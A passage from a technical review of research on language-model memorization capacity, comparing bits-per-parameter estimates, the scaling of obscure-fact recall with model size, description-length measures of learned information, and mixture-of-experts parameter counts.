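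Basareh and colleagues conclude that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This seems to contradict the other studies because it leaves out the embedding table, which grows with the number of facts, since every subject and object in their data has its own token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the smallest network that learned it was 19 numbers wide. It had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside. Dividing the bits by the 4,617 alone gives over 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. Counting all parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter.

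Their criticism of earlier work is more convincing. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, their networks needed to be much larger to learn the same facts. Some published estimates of capacity may therefore be too low.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits because they used real company records, whose information content is unknown. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a network could be trained on and still recall 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters outside the embedding table. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at around 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks could memorize hardly any facts to that accuracy.

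Lu and colleagues saw the same linear growth with facts from Wikidata, a public database. They estimated that storing all of its 15 billion facts in 100 training passes would take about 1 trillion parameters, or 67 per fact. Many real facts are redundant, but this made them easier to store only in some cases. Learning a company's type made its type code easier to store, but learning who represents a company did not help with storing which company that person represents. Those two facts took up as much room as unrelated ones.

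The figures differ by a factor of ten, but in nearly all of these experiments storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Comparisons between networks of different sizes are therefore more reliable than any single figure for bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate the size of released models to the facts they can recall.

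### What an 8-billion-parameter model must leave out

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the 15 trillion tokens used to train one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even that looks low for plain text. At a typical four bytes per token, it would be about 60 terabytes.

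Much of this text is predictable, so a fairer comparison uses only the unpredictable part. The refitted additive formula has an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. If that figure applied to this text, 15 trillion tokens would contain about 4.9 terabytes of unpredictable detail, still roughly 1,400 times what the model can hold.

This calculation extends a measurement on networks with at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times as large. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits, measured on networks of up to 500 million parameters, would give the larger network a capacity of 2 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues have some indirect evidence that their figure carries over to larger models. From small networks, they derived a formula that uses the ratio of capacity to dataset size to predict how well one can tell whether a given text was in the training data. For a model with 1.5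 billion parameters and three amounts of text, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. In any case, the capacity estimate would have to be too low by a factor of a thousand for the text to fit.

A model with so little room lowers its loss most by storing regularities, because they save bits each time they apply. Suppose a rule of grammar takes 10,000 bits to store and saves a hundredth of a bit per token, which adds up to 150 billion bits over 15 trillion tokens. A ten-digit telephone number that appears once takes 33 bits to store and saves only 33. Training lowers the total loss, which is the total length of the description, so it favours the rule. It also favours some particulars, such as a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages. But it doesn't allocate space perfectly, as the experiments with junk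 biographies show.

### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with short, deduplicated passages of web text. To separate memorized details from general knowledge, they counted only the bits that a network saved beyond what a better language model, trained on more text, could predict. The memorized amount increased with the size of the dataset until the dataset exceeded the network's capacity, then decreased as the network replaced details of individual passages with patterns that apply to many.

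The specific details that remained were mostly unusual. In a network with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The network could reproduce one Japanese passage from its first token. However, networks trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training text hardly more often than passages outside it. Nearly all their successful completions came from general knowledge of the language.

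The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity, peaked near the point where the two were equal, and then fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent because, in its full form, the test loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The peak may occur because a network just large enough to memorize every passage uses all its parameters to do so, and then makes confident but wrong predictions about new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that when there is too much data to store each passage separately, the network must share information between passages, which leads it to generalize.

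The peak depends on training for a very long time on the same passages. A model that reads most of its text once has little chance to memorize it. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is also far beyond the peak for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Networks can also generalize when they have enough room to memorize their training data. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, a form of arithmetic with a fixed set of whole numbers. Some had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize all the training examples, yet they learned the general rule without memorizing first. Larger networks did memorize first, starting at roughly the size where memorizing random labels became faster than learning the rule. The outcome depended on which solution training reached sooner, and spare capacity alone did not determine that.

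The ceilings measured with random strings also don't show how much of its capacity a network fills when it learns from ordinary text, or how much a larger capacity would improve its predictions. Nothing a network stores from old random strings helps it predict new ones, so with 2,048 equally likely tokens, it can't average less than 11 bits per token on new strings. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the storage but doesn't change that limit. On real text, the refitted additive formula predicts that doubling the parameters cuts the size term of the loss by about 21%. Extra storage can contribute to that reduction only if what the network stores comes up again in new text.

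## Do larger released models know more, and can better training replace size?

Released models learn from ordinary text, in which some facts appear on thousands of pages and others on one or two. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy on these facts by nearly the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on facts that the training text rarely mentions. In a survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe,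 Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still describe failures on rare knowledge as persistent, although scaling has improved average performance.

### A test of obscure facts

In April 2026, Bojie Li of Pine AI extended the comparison to models from many developers in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, revised in July. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The hard ones ask either for a fact from Wikidata, such as the year a museum opened, or for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one detail of their work. A model can't work out such answers. It may narrow a town's founding to about 500 plausible years, but storing the exact year still takes about 9 bits.

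The tiers are based on six reference models. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in parameters, across 93 open models from 19 developers.

| Tier | Reference model | Example | Rise per tenfold size |
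|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 |
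| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 2 |

The 93 models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Averaged over the tiers, their accuracy follows

accuracy ≈ 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀ N,

with N in billions. That gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1 trillion. The formula accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, N is the total number of parameters, which predicted accuracy better than the active number did.

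A logarithmic rise is compatible with the laboratory finding that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The harder tiers cover many more facts. For example, there are only about 200 national capitals but a huge number of towns and museums. A model with ten times the capacity could therefore hold ten times as many facts and still gain only about one tier on the test.

How a developer trains a model can matter as much as a severalfold difference in size. Llama 3.1 70B scored like a model about four times as large, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like one with 18 billion. Part of such gaps, however, comes from how readily a model attempts an answer.

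### How much of the correlation is built in?

The way the questions were selected favours a correlation between score and size. Bojie Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a stronger reference model failed where a weaker one succeeded. This often means the question is ambiguous, but the rule also removes facts that a smaller model knows and a larger one doesn't. After this filter, the smallest reference model should answer the questions in one of the seven tiers (14%), and the one with 1 trillion parameters should answer those in five (71%). The reference models alone therefore produce an average rise of 17 points for every tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 points measured, so the slope mostly reflects how the questions were chosen.

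The filter could not easily have produced the close fit of the other 88 models. A question that survived only because the larger reference models happened to know the answer would not separate large from small models made by other developers. Keeping the dropped questions would have lowered the slope by only about 15%, even if they had shown no relation to size. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI that did not go through this filter, offers an independent check. Size also accounts for 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores, but only ten of the open models had published results.

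Larger models also tend to train on more text, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from data. But the difference in data is fairly small. Going by the medians in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, a model with 30 billion parameters would train on about 6 trillion tokens, only twice the roughly 3 trillion for a model with 3 billion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) published the most thorough criticism, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They reran the first version of the study, which covered 89 open models and subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Contrary to the study's description, its code raised negative tier scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. They also found 131 questions that they judged ambiguous or thought had wrong reference answers. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in,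 but there are capes with that name in Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica.

Removing the floor at zero lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. It had a much larger effect on the paper's most publicized results, its estimates of the size of closed models. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC took this drop as a sign that the method was unreliable, and did not consider the new figure a better estimate. However, recall rose with the logarithm of size in every subset of open models they tried.

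In his reply, Bojie Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the July revision, which removes 89 ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

Without the penalty, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51%. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its lower score is weak evidence that it has stored less.

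### The case that training replaces size

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, argued that developers need fewer and fewer parameters for the same performance. They defined a model's "capability density" as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same benchmark scores, and they estimated it in three steps:

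1. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula with one term for size and one for data to their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score, using larger and better-trained models.
3. They worked backwards from a released model's score to a loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

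The benchmarks covered general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming. Among 29 open models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later doubling time of 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025.

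Density rises when a small model is trained on more text, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. By Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which gives it a density of 2.9 with no improvement in method. Llama 1 was trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so the amount of text may explain roughly a threefold rise in density, while the total rise was more than thirtyfold. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more text and better text together. They also acknowledge that some developers include material resembling the benchmarks in their training text, which inflates scores.

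Sturb and LawrenceC distrust the law, partly because its reference curve starts from tiny models. The exact doubling time is indeed doubtful. Shrinking an existing model doesn't reliably raise density. Of the compressed models Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from, possibly because the others had too little training after compression.

### Obscure facts do not follow the trend

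If the Densing Law applied to obscure facts, newer models should recall more of them than older models of the same size. Bojie Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding release date to the formula for accuracy. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the Densing Law would require 1.29. Slow progress is still possible, since the upper end of the interval corresponds to effective size growing about 1.8-fold a year, but the Densing Law's doubling every 3.5 months would mean nearly elevenfold growth a year. Sturb and LawrenceC had also found no substantial trend in the data from the first version of Li's study, using either scoring method and even after allowing for differences between developers and model families.

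The Densing Law describes the best model at each date, while the regression describes the average one. This slight difference can't explain the contrast in their results, because the same kind of regression shows progress on other tests. The table uses scores that developers published for open models, except in the first row.

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
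|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, all seven tiers | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size improved by about 24 points a year, though leaked test questions may have contributed. MMLU also requires a lot of knowledge, but much of it is textbook material that appears in many documents. Better training therefore seems to add common knowledge to a model of fixed size, but little or no rare knowledge.

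The flat trend also makes it less likely that larger models know more merely because they were trained on more text. Training sets grew about tenfold between Llama 1 and Llama 3, yet newer models did no better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This isn't enough to conclude that the models have run out of capacity, because developers may have added text about mathematics and programming that doesn't contain such facts, and newer models may refuse to answer more often.

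How often a fact is mentioned matters as well as the amount of text. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, presumably because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't give its opening date. A larger model may know more because it can learn a fact from fewer mentions, rather than because a smaller one has run out of capacity.

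In 30 comparisons, letting a model reason before it answered raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7. Reasoning can help a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned, such as the year a museum was founded.

### Knowledge and code under a fixed budget

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of size. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison at Meta, training models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They found the best size at each budget separately for knowledge questions and for programming tasks, forming their hypothesis on one set of benchmarks and checking it on another. The best model for every knowledge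 benchmark was larger than the one recommended for general text and trained on fewer tokens, while the best model for every programming benchmark was smaller and trained on more tokens.

The training text might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues tested this by varying both shares widely at the smallest budget. Raising the share of text relevant to a skill increased the best model size for that skill. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and the best model size for knowledge grew faster as the share rose. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

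Roberts and colleagues' explanation is that facts are harder to compress. Consistent with this, benchmarks that included rarer programming languages favoured larger models than benchmarks limited to Python did. However, they could not test this pattern properly, varied the mixture only at the smallest budget, and used code to stand for reasoning in general. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* similarly found, using other reasoning tasks, that memorization favours fewer tokens per parameter than reasoning does.

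The effect is moderate. The best model size differed between loss on web pages and loss on code by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by just over 10% at the three largest. With some training mixtures, the gap reached almost 50%. Both skills still improve with both resources.

Recall of rarely mentioned facts thus depends most clearly on size, and no developer of open models has yet found a training method that can substitute for many parameters in this area. Skill at programming, mathematics and scientific reasoning fits into a small model much more easily, although larger models still tend to score higher. Knowledge that many documents repeat falls in between. A developer can also avoid the need to store rare facts by letting the model look up relevant documents while answering. Kandpal and colleagues found that this makes the model's accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared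 in its training text.

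## Do trained networks use up their capacity?

Recent estimates suggest that compute-optimal networks still have unused capacity. If networks stop improving because they are full, the information in them should grow in proportion to their parameters and come close to the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that networks can hold when they memorize. They should also fill up well before they reach their size floor, because limited size already adds to the loss of a compute-optimal network, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula.

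### Describing a network by its training

A parameter count is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. Before training, the parameters are random numbers that anyone can reproduce from the program and the seed of its random number generator, so an untrained network with a billion parameters contains almost no information. If it trains on one sentence, the program, the seed and the sentence are enough to reproduce it. The number of bits in such a description, called the description length, is an upper bound on the information in the network, since a shorter description may exist. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits also gives a description, but its length depends only on the number of parameters. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) warns that a plain parameter count can overstate or understate a model's effective capacity, because models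 may use different numbers of digits in each parameter.

The prequential code describes the training process instead of the parameters. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the network's own probabilities, so each token takes as many bits as its loss. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train on it, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this with each batch until the text runs out. The total message length in bits is the area under the training loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained network.

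The flaw is that most of the message describes the text. Even a perfect predictor would need as many bits as the text's entropy to transmit it, so the message keeps growing after the network has stopped learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the amount a network can store, by contrast, has a fixed limit. The usual remedy is to subtract the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same text, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final value. For random tokens that a network reads once, this difference is about zero, as it should be.

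The table shows the results of both calculations for the refitted formula, assuming the loss partway through a run equals the final loss of a shorter run. The last two columns are in bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Whole code | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 79 | 5.9 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 64 | 2.5 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 58 | 1.1 |
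| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 6,600 | 110 |

In every row, the whole code is longer than a plain 32-bit copy of the parameters. Subtraction helps a lot, but the last figure still can't be the amount the network holds, since a 32-bit number can't store 110 bits. For heavily overtrained networks, the estimate is far too high to be useful.

### Information grows more slowly than size

The first three rows show a trend that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, used to explain why large language models predict new text almost as well as their training text. If the data term of the loss is B/D^β, the area above the final loss is

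β/(1 − β) · B · D^(1−β) nats.

With β = 0.37, the information grows as D^0.63. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it also grows as N^0.63, so multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the information by only 4.3.

Finzi and colleagues also measured the area on real loss curves. They used the saved version of each Pythia model that had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The estimated information grew as N^(0.5 ± 0.1).

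This is evidence about growth but not about how full the models were. The fitted line gives about 19 bits per parameter at 1 billion parameters and 5.5 at 12 billion, both above the measured storage ceilings. It falls below 4 bits per parameter only at 20 to 30 billion, larger than any model in the series. The slow growth also follows from the shape of the loss curve, since any positive β produces it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the information is low.

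The subtraction is also questionable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that both code lengths are upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds is not generally an upper bound. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected difference does bound a network's description length when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Image classifiers can come close to such a fit, but language models that read their text once and finish with a loss of about 2 nats per token do not.

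### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid the cost of the text by giving up on transmitting any particular text. The network they describe is called the student. A second network, the teacher, trains on real text and stays slightly ahead. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text from its own probabilities, using a random number generator whose seed the receiver knows.
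2. The sender accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes accepted batches as likely as they would be if the teacher had written them.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate. The receiver has the same student and the same seed, and so can regenerate the batch.
4. Both train their copy of the student on the batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher. If the teacher gives batch x the probability Q(x) and the student gives it P(x), the candidate's number takes about

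KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) bits,

plus an overhead that is negligible for large batches. Suppose the next word is either "cat" or "dog", the student thinks both equally likely, and the teacher gives "cat" a probability of three quarters. Sending the word in the student's code costs 1 bit. Requential coding costs 0.19 bits, because it covers only the disagreement. If the two networks agreed exactly, the cost would be close to zero, however unpredictable the word remained.

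Finding a suitable candidate would take far too long, since the number of candidates to search grows as 2 to the power of the code's length in bits. But one can measure that length without sending the code. Qiu and colleagues sampled the student's training text directly from the teacher and added up the disagreements between the two, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. To shorten the code, they averaged the teacher's parameters over recent steps so that the student would not follow random fluctuations. They also occasionally replaced the teacher with a copy of the student and trained that copy on real data until it matched the old teacher's loss. The new teacher was usually closer to the student than the old one had been.

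For transformers with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. It also separates structure from noise. After training on 5 billion tokens, it was short for uniformly random strings and trivially repetitive ones, longer for images and longest for text. The prequential code was about equally long for random strings, images and text.

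### About one bit per parameter

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the requential code came to about 1 bit per parameter. Except in the smallest networks, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of network size, for images and for web text with networks of up to 1 billion parameters. One bit per parameter is half of Allen-Zhu and Li's ceiling for often-repeated facts and less than a third of Morris and colleagues' ceiling for random strings. The code length is an upper bound on the information in the students, so they may hold even less. This is much stronger evidence that the networks aren't full than the Pythia estimate, which was above the ceilings.

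Qiu and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes at the same loss. They took the smallest network's final loss as the target and measured how many bits each larger network had accumulated by the time it reached that loss. The number of bits fell as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. They also trained groups of one, two, four or eight networks, with 77 million parameters each, and averaged the predictions within each group. Larger groups needed fewer bits to match the final loss of a single network. If reaching a low loss required a fixed amount of stored information, the code should have been about the same length at every size.

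### How much structure a network can find

If capacity does not limit the information in a network, the text and the computation may. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with a given amount of computation can learn from data. It is the length of the program that, among all programs that run within that amount of computation, minimizes its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The observer cannot distinguish the remaining bits from noise.

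Learnable structure in this sense usually grows with computation. One of the paper's experiments trained models on records of chess games, with the final board written either before or after the moves. Putting the board first makes a game harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the position arose. Models trained on this order learned more structure, and did better when they later learned to judge which side was ahead. With little computation, the difference in structure disappeared.

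Learnable structure also grows with the amount of data, but less than proportionally. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues show that, for data that follow the additive formula, the prequential estimate rises to a limit of β/(1 − β) · B · D^(1−β) nats as computation grows without bound, where D is now the size of the dataset to be described. With the refitted constants, a trillion tokens contain about 71 billion bits (9 gigabytes) of learnable structure and 2.6 trillion bits of unpredictable detail. A network with 20 billion parameters could hold the structure at 3.6 bits per parameter. But the best network size keeps growing with computation, so the information per parameter approaches zero.

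This is a calculation, not a measurement of how full networks are. It uses the same rough subtraction, which typically gives several times as many bits as requential coding. The paper's more general argument doesn't depend on the additive formula, but it assumes that larger models learn more from each example, so it isn't evidence that they do.

### Learning more from each example

Other findings also support that assumption. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens and fewer training steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result separately from their power laws. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that larger models also tended to learn facts with less training, though small LLaMA-style models sometimes matched or beat larger recurrent ones.

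This suggests an alternative to the storage interpretation. A larger network may do better on the same text because it learns more of the useful structure from each example, while the smaller one leaves some of its capacity unused. Qiu and colleagues explain their equal-loss comparison this way. A network that learns faster needs less guidance from the teacher to reach the target, so its code is shorter. On this view, a larger network need not fill more of its capacity, and at the same number of tokens per parameter it fills a smaller share.

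In the additive formula, a network's size sets a floor on its loss that more data cannot lower. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue from such formulas that a smaller network cannot learn some of what a large one learns, even with unlimited data, though they concede that the power laws may not hold that far. If larger networks were only more sample-efficient, as the rival interpretation holds, a small network could catch up given enough text. That interpretation therefore explains why larger networks are ahead after a given amount of text better than it explains a permanent floor.

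### What the code leaves out

Requential coding compresses the student, and nobody has shown that an ordinarily trained network is equally compressible. The student never trains on the real text. If the teacher has memorized a telephone number that appeared once, the student can learn it only if the teacher generates it. Such details hardly affect the average loss, so a student can nearly match its teacher's loss without them. An ordinary network may therefore hold more information than the student's code contains, and the extra would be the kind that the storage experiments measured.

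The code also never gets shorter. A network may learn something, forget it and learn it again, and the code grows each time. The student holds no more information than the code and probably less, so the figure of 1 bit per parameter is even stronger evidence that trained networks aren't full. But the same growth weakens the comparison at equal loss. A small network takes more steps to reach the target loss, and if it forgets more along the way, its code will contain more repetition. Its code would then be longer because it learned less efficiently, not because it stores more information.

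The larger networks in this comparison also use more computation, because the receiver has to repeat the training to decode the message, and each token takes more computation in a larger network. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation explains part of the larger networks' advantage. They think small networks could be compressed further if a larger network helped to encode their training data.

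The low figures come from compute-optimal training and may not apply to overtrained networks. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on the same 2 billion tokens. For the small, overtrained ones, an idealized 4-bit copy of the parameters gave about as good a guarantee of performance on new data as the requential code did. This implies that the code had grown to roughly 4 bits per parameter, which is too long to rule out that these networks were full. A released model trained on well over a thousand tokens per parameter could be much closer to its capacity than the compute-optimal networks were.

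Even a compute-optimal network that stores less than the ceiling of 2 bits per parameter on average may still have no room for more rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored much less per parameter when facts appeared less often or were mixed with junk text. For facts that appear a few times on the web, the ceiling may be far lower than 2 bits, so a network at 1 bit per parameter could already hold about as much as ordinary training can put into it.

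### How rare material gets lost

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for why a network can fail to learn something rare even when it has room for it. They trained small linear networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Each network had room for a fixed number of features, and training kept those that reduced the average loss most, which favoured common tasks. Training for up to ten times as long did not change this. In another test, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from the batch but lost it before the next one because updates from common tasks overwrote it, while wider networks retained enough to learn more from later batches.

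They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted invented tasks at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. When this task was rare, only the larger models learned it. Yet the task needs almost no capacity, since the ordering can be written in 525 bits and even a network with 4 million parameters can store several million bits.

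The parameter updates suggested interference. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often happened to align with the direction that mattered for the task, with an average similarity of 0.10 (1 means identical). In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average was close to zero. Spacing also mattered, as inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left a higher loss on the task than inserting one in every batch.

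This account draws on both interpretations. As in the storage interpretation, common material crowds out rare material when parameters are scarce. But the limit is on how many features a network can keep apart during training, which need not correspond to a limit in bits. Huang and colleagues regard their account as complementary to explanations based on sample efficiency or on what a network can express. They did not test overtrained models, where a true storage limit is most likely.

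### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could combine the two existing designs by inserting random facts, whose information content is known exactly, into ordinary text at controlled frequencies. They would train networks of several sizes on this text, from the compute-optimal point to far beyond it, then measure how many bits of the inserted facts each network had stored, how well it predicted ordinary text, and how long its requential code was.

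If small networks are full, their recall should level off at an amount proportional to their size, and further exposures to the same facts should not help. Learning new facts should make them forget old ones or raise their loss on ordinary text. If small networks instead learn less from each example, more exposures should let them catch up with larger ones without getting worse at anything else. If interference is the cause, a small network should remember more when the same number of exposures are evenly spread than when long gaps separate them.

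A full network and one that suffers from interference could look alike, since both lose old material when they learn something new. To tell them apart, researchers could keep training a small network on its old text while slowly adding new facts. A network with spare room should eventually hold both, but a full one could not, however carefully they trained it.

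## Is it stored parameters or computation per token that matters?

An ordinary (dense) network uses every parameter on every token, so doubling its parameters doubles both its storage and its computation per token. The experiments behind the scaling laws increased the two together, so they can't show which one lowers the size floor. The parameter count can stand for both only when they rise together. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats parameters and computation per example as separate dimensions of capacity.

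Several newer designs separate parameter count from computation per token. Mixture-of-experts models and lookup memories add parameters with little extra computation, while looped models add only computation by running the same parameters several times. Extra stored parameters help with reasoning as well as with recalling facts, so reasoning doesn't depend on computation alone.

### More parameters at the same computation

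The experts in a mixture-of-experts model replace some of the transformer's feed-forward layers. For each token, a small router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares models that all use 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. In the last column, a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters replaces some of the experts. All figures except the loss are scores in percent.

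| Test | Dense, 4.1 billion | Experts, 26.7 billion | Experts and table, 26.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 2.091 | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 66.0 | 75.4 | 78.2 |

The model with experts had 6.5 times as many parameters as the dense model and did no more computation per token, yet its loss was 0.13 lower. It scored 16 points higher on TriviaQA and 23 points higher on GSM8K, so the extra parameters did much more than store trivia. Each expert also computes a different function, so a model with more experts can treat more kinds of token differently. The comparison shows that a network can improve a lot without more computation per token, but not whether it improves by storing more or by expressing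 more functions.

Abnar and colleagues varied sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive, from 0 to 98%. At every training budget from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, the best sparse models reached a lower loss than the best dense ones. This is partly because a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens with the same budget. When they instead held the total number of parameters fixed, increasing sparsity helped only up to a point. Below about 500 million parameters, the dense model was best at most budgets, apparently because a small network needs most of its computation.

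*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* reports a direct test on models with 1.1 billion total parameters each and equal training compute. Models with two and four experts used 36% and 61% less computation per token than the dense model, so they could train on more text, and this gave them a lower loss. The paper's formula, fitted to more than 280 runs, predicts the same tradeoff at larger scale. For 10²² training operations, the predicted optimum is 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens for a dense model, and 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts.

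### Which parameter count belongs in the formula?

For models trained on a fixed number of tokens, *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss, while active parameters alone explained 64%. This agrees with the finding that total parameters better predict how many obscure facts released models recall. But once the fit also included the number of experts and the number used per token, it explained about 98% with either count, as expected, since each count can then be nearly calculated from the other. The advantage of total parameters in the simple fit also depends on how widely each count varied among the models.

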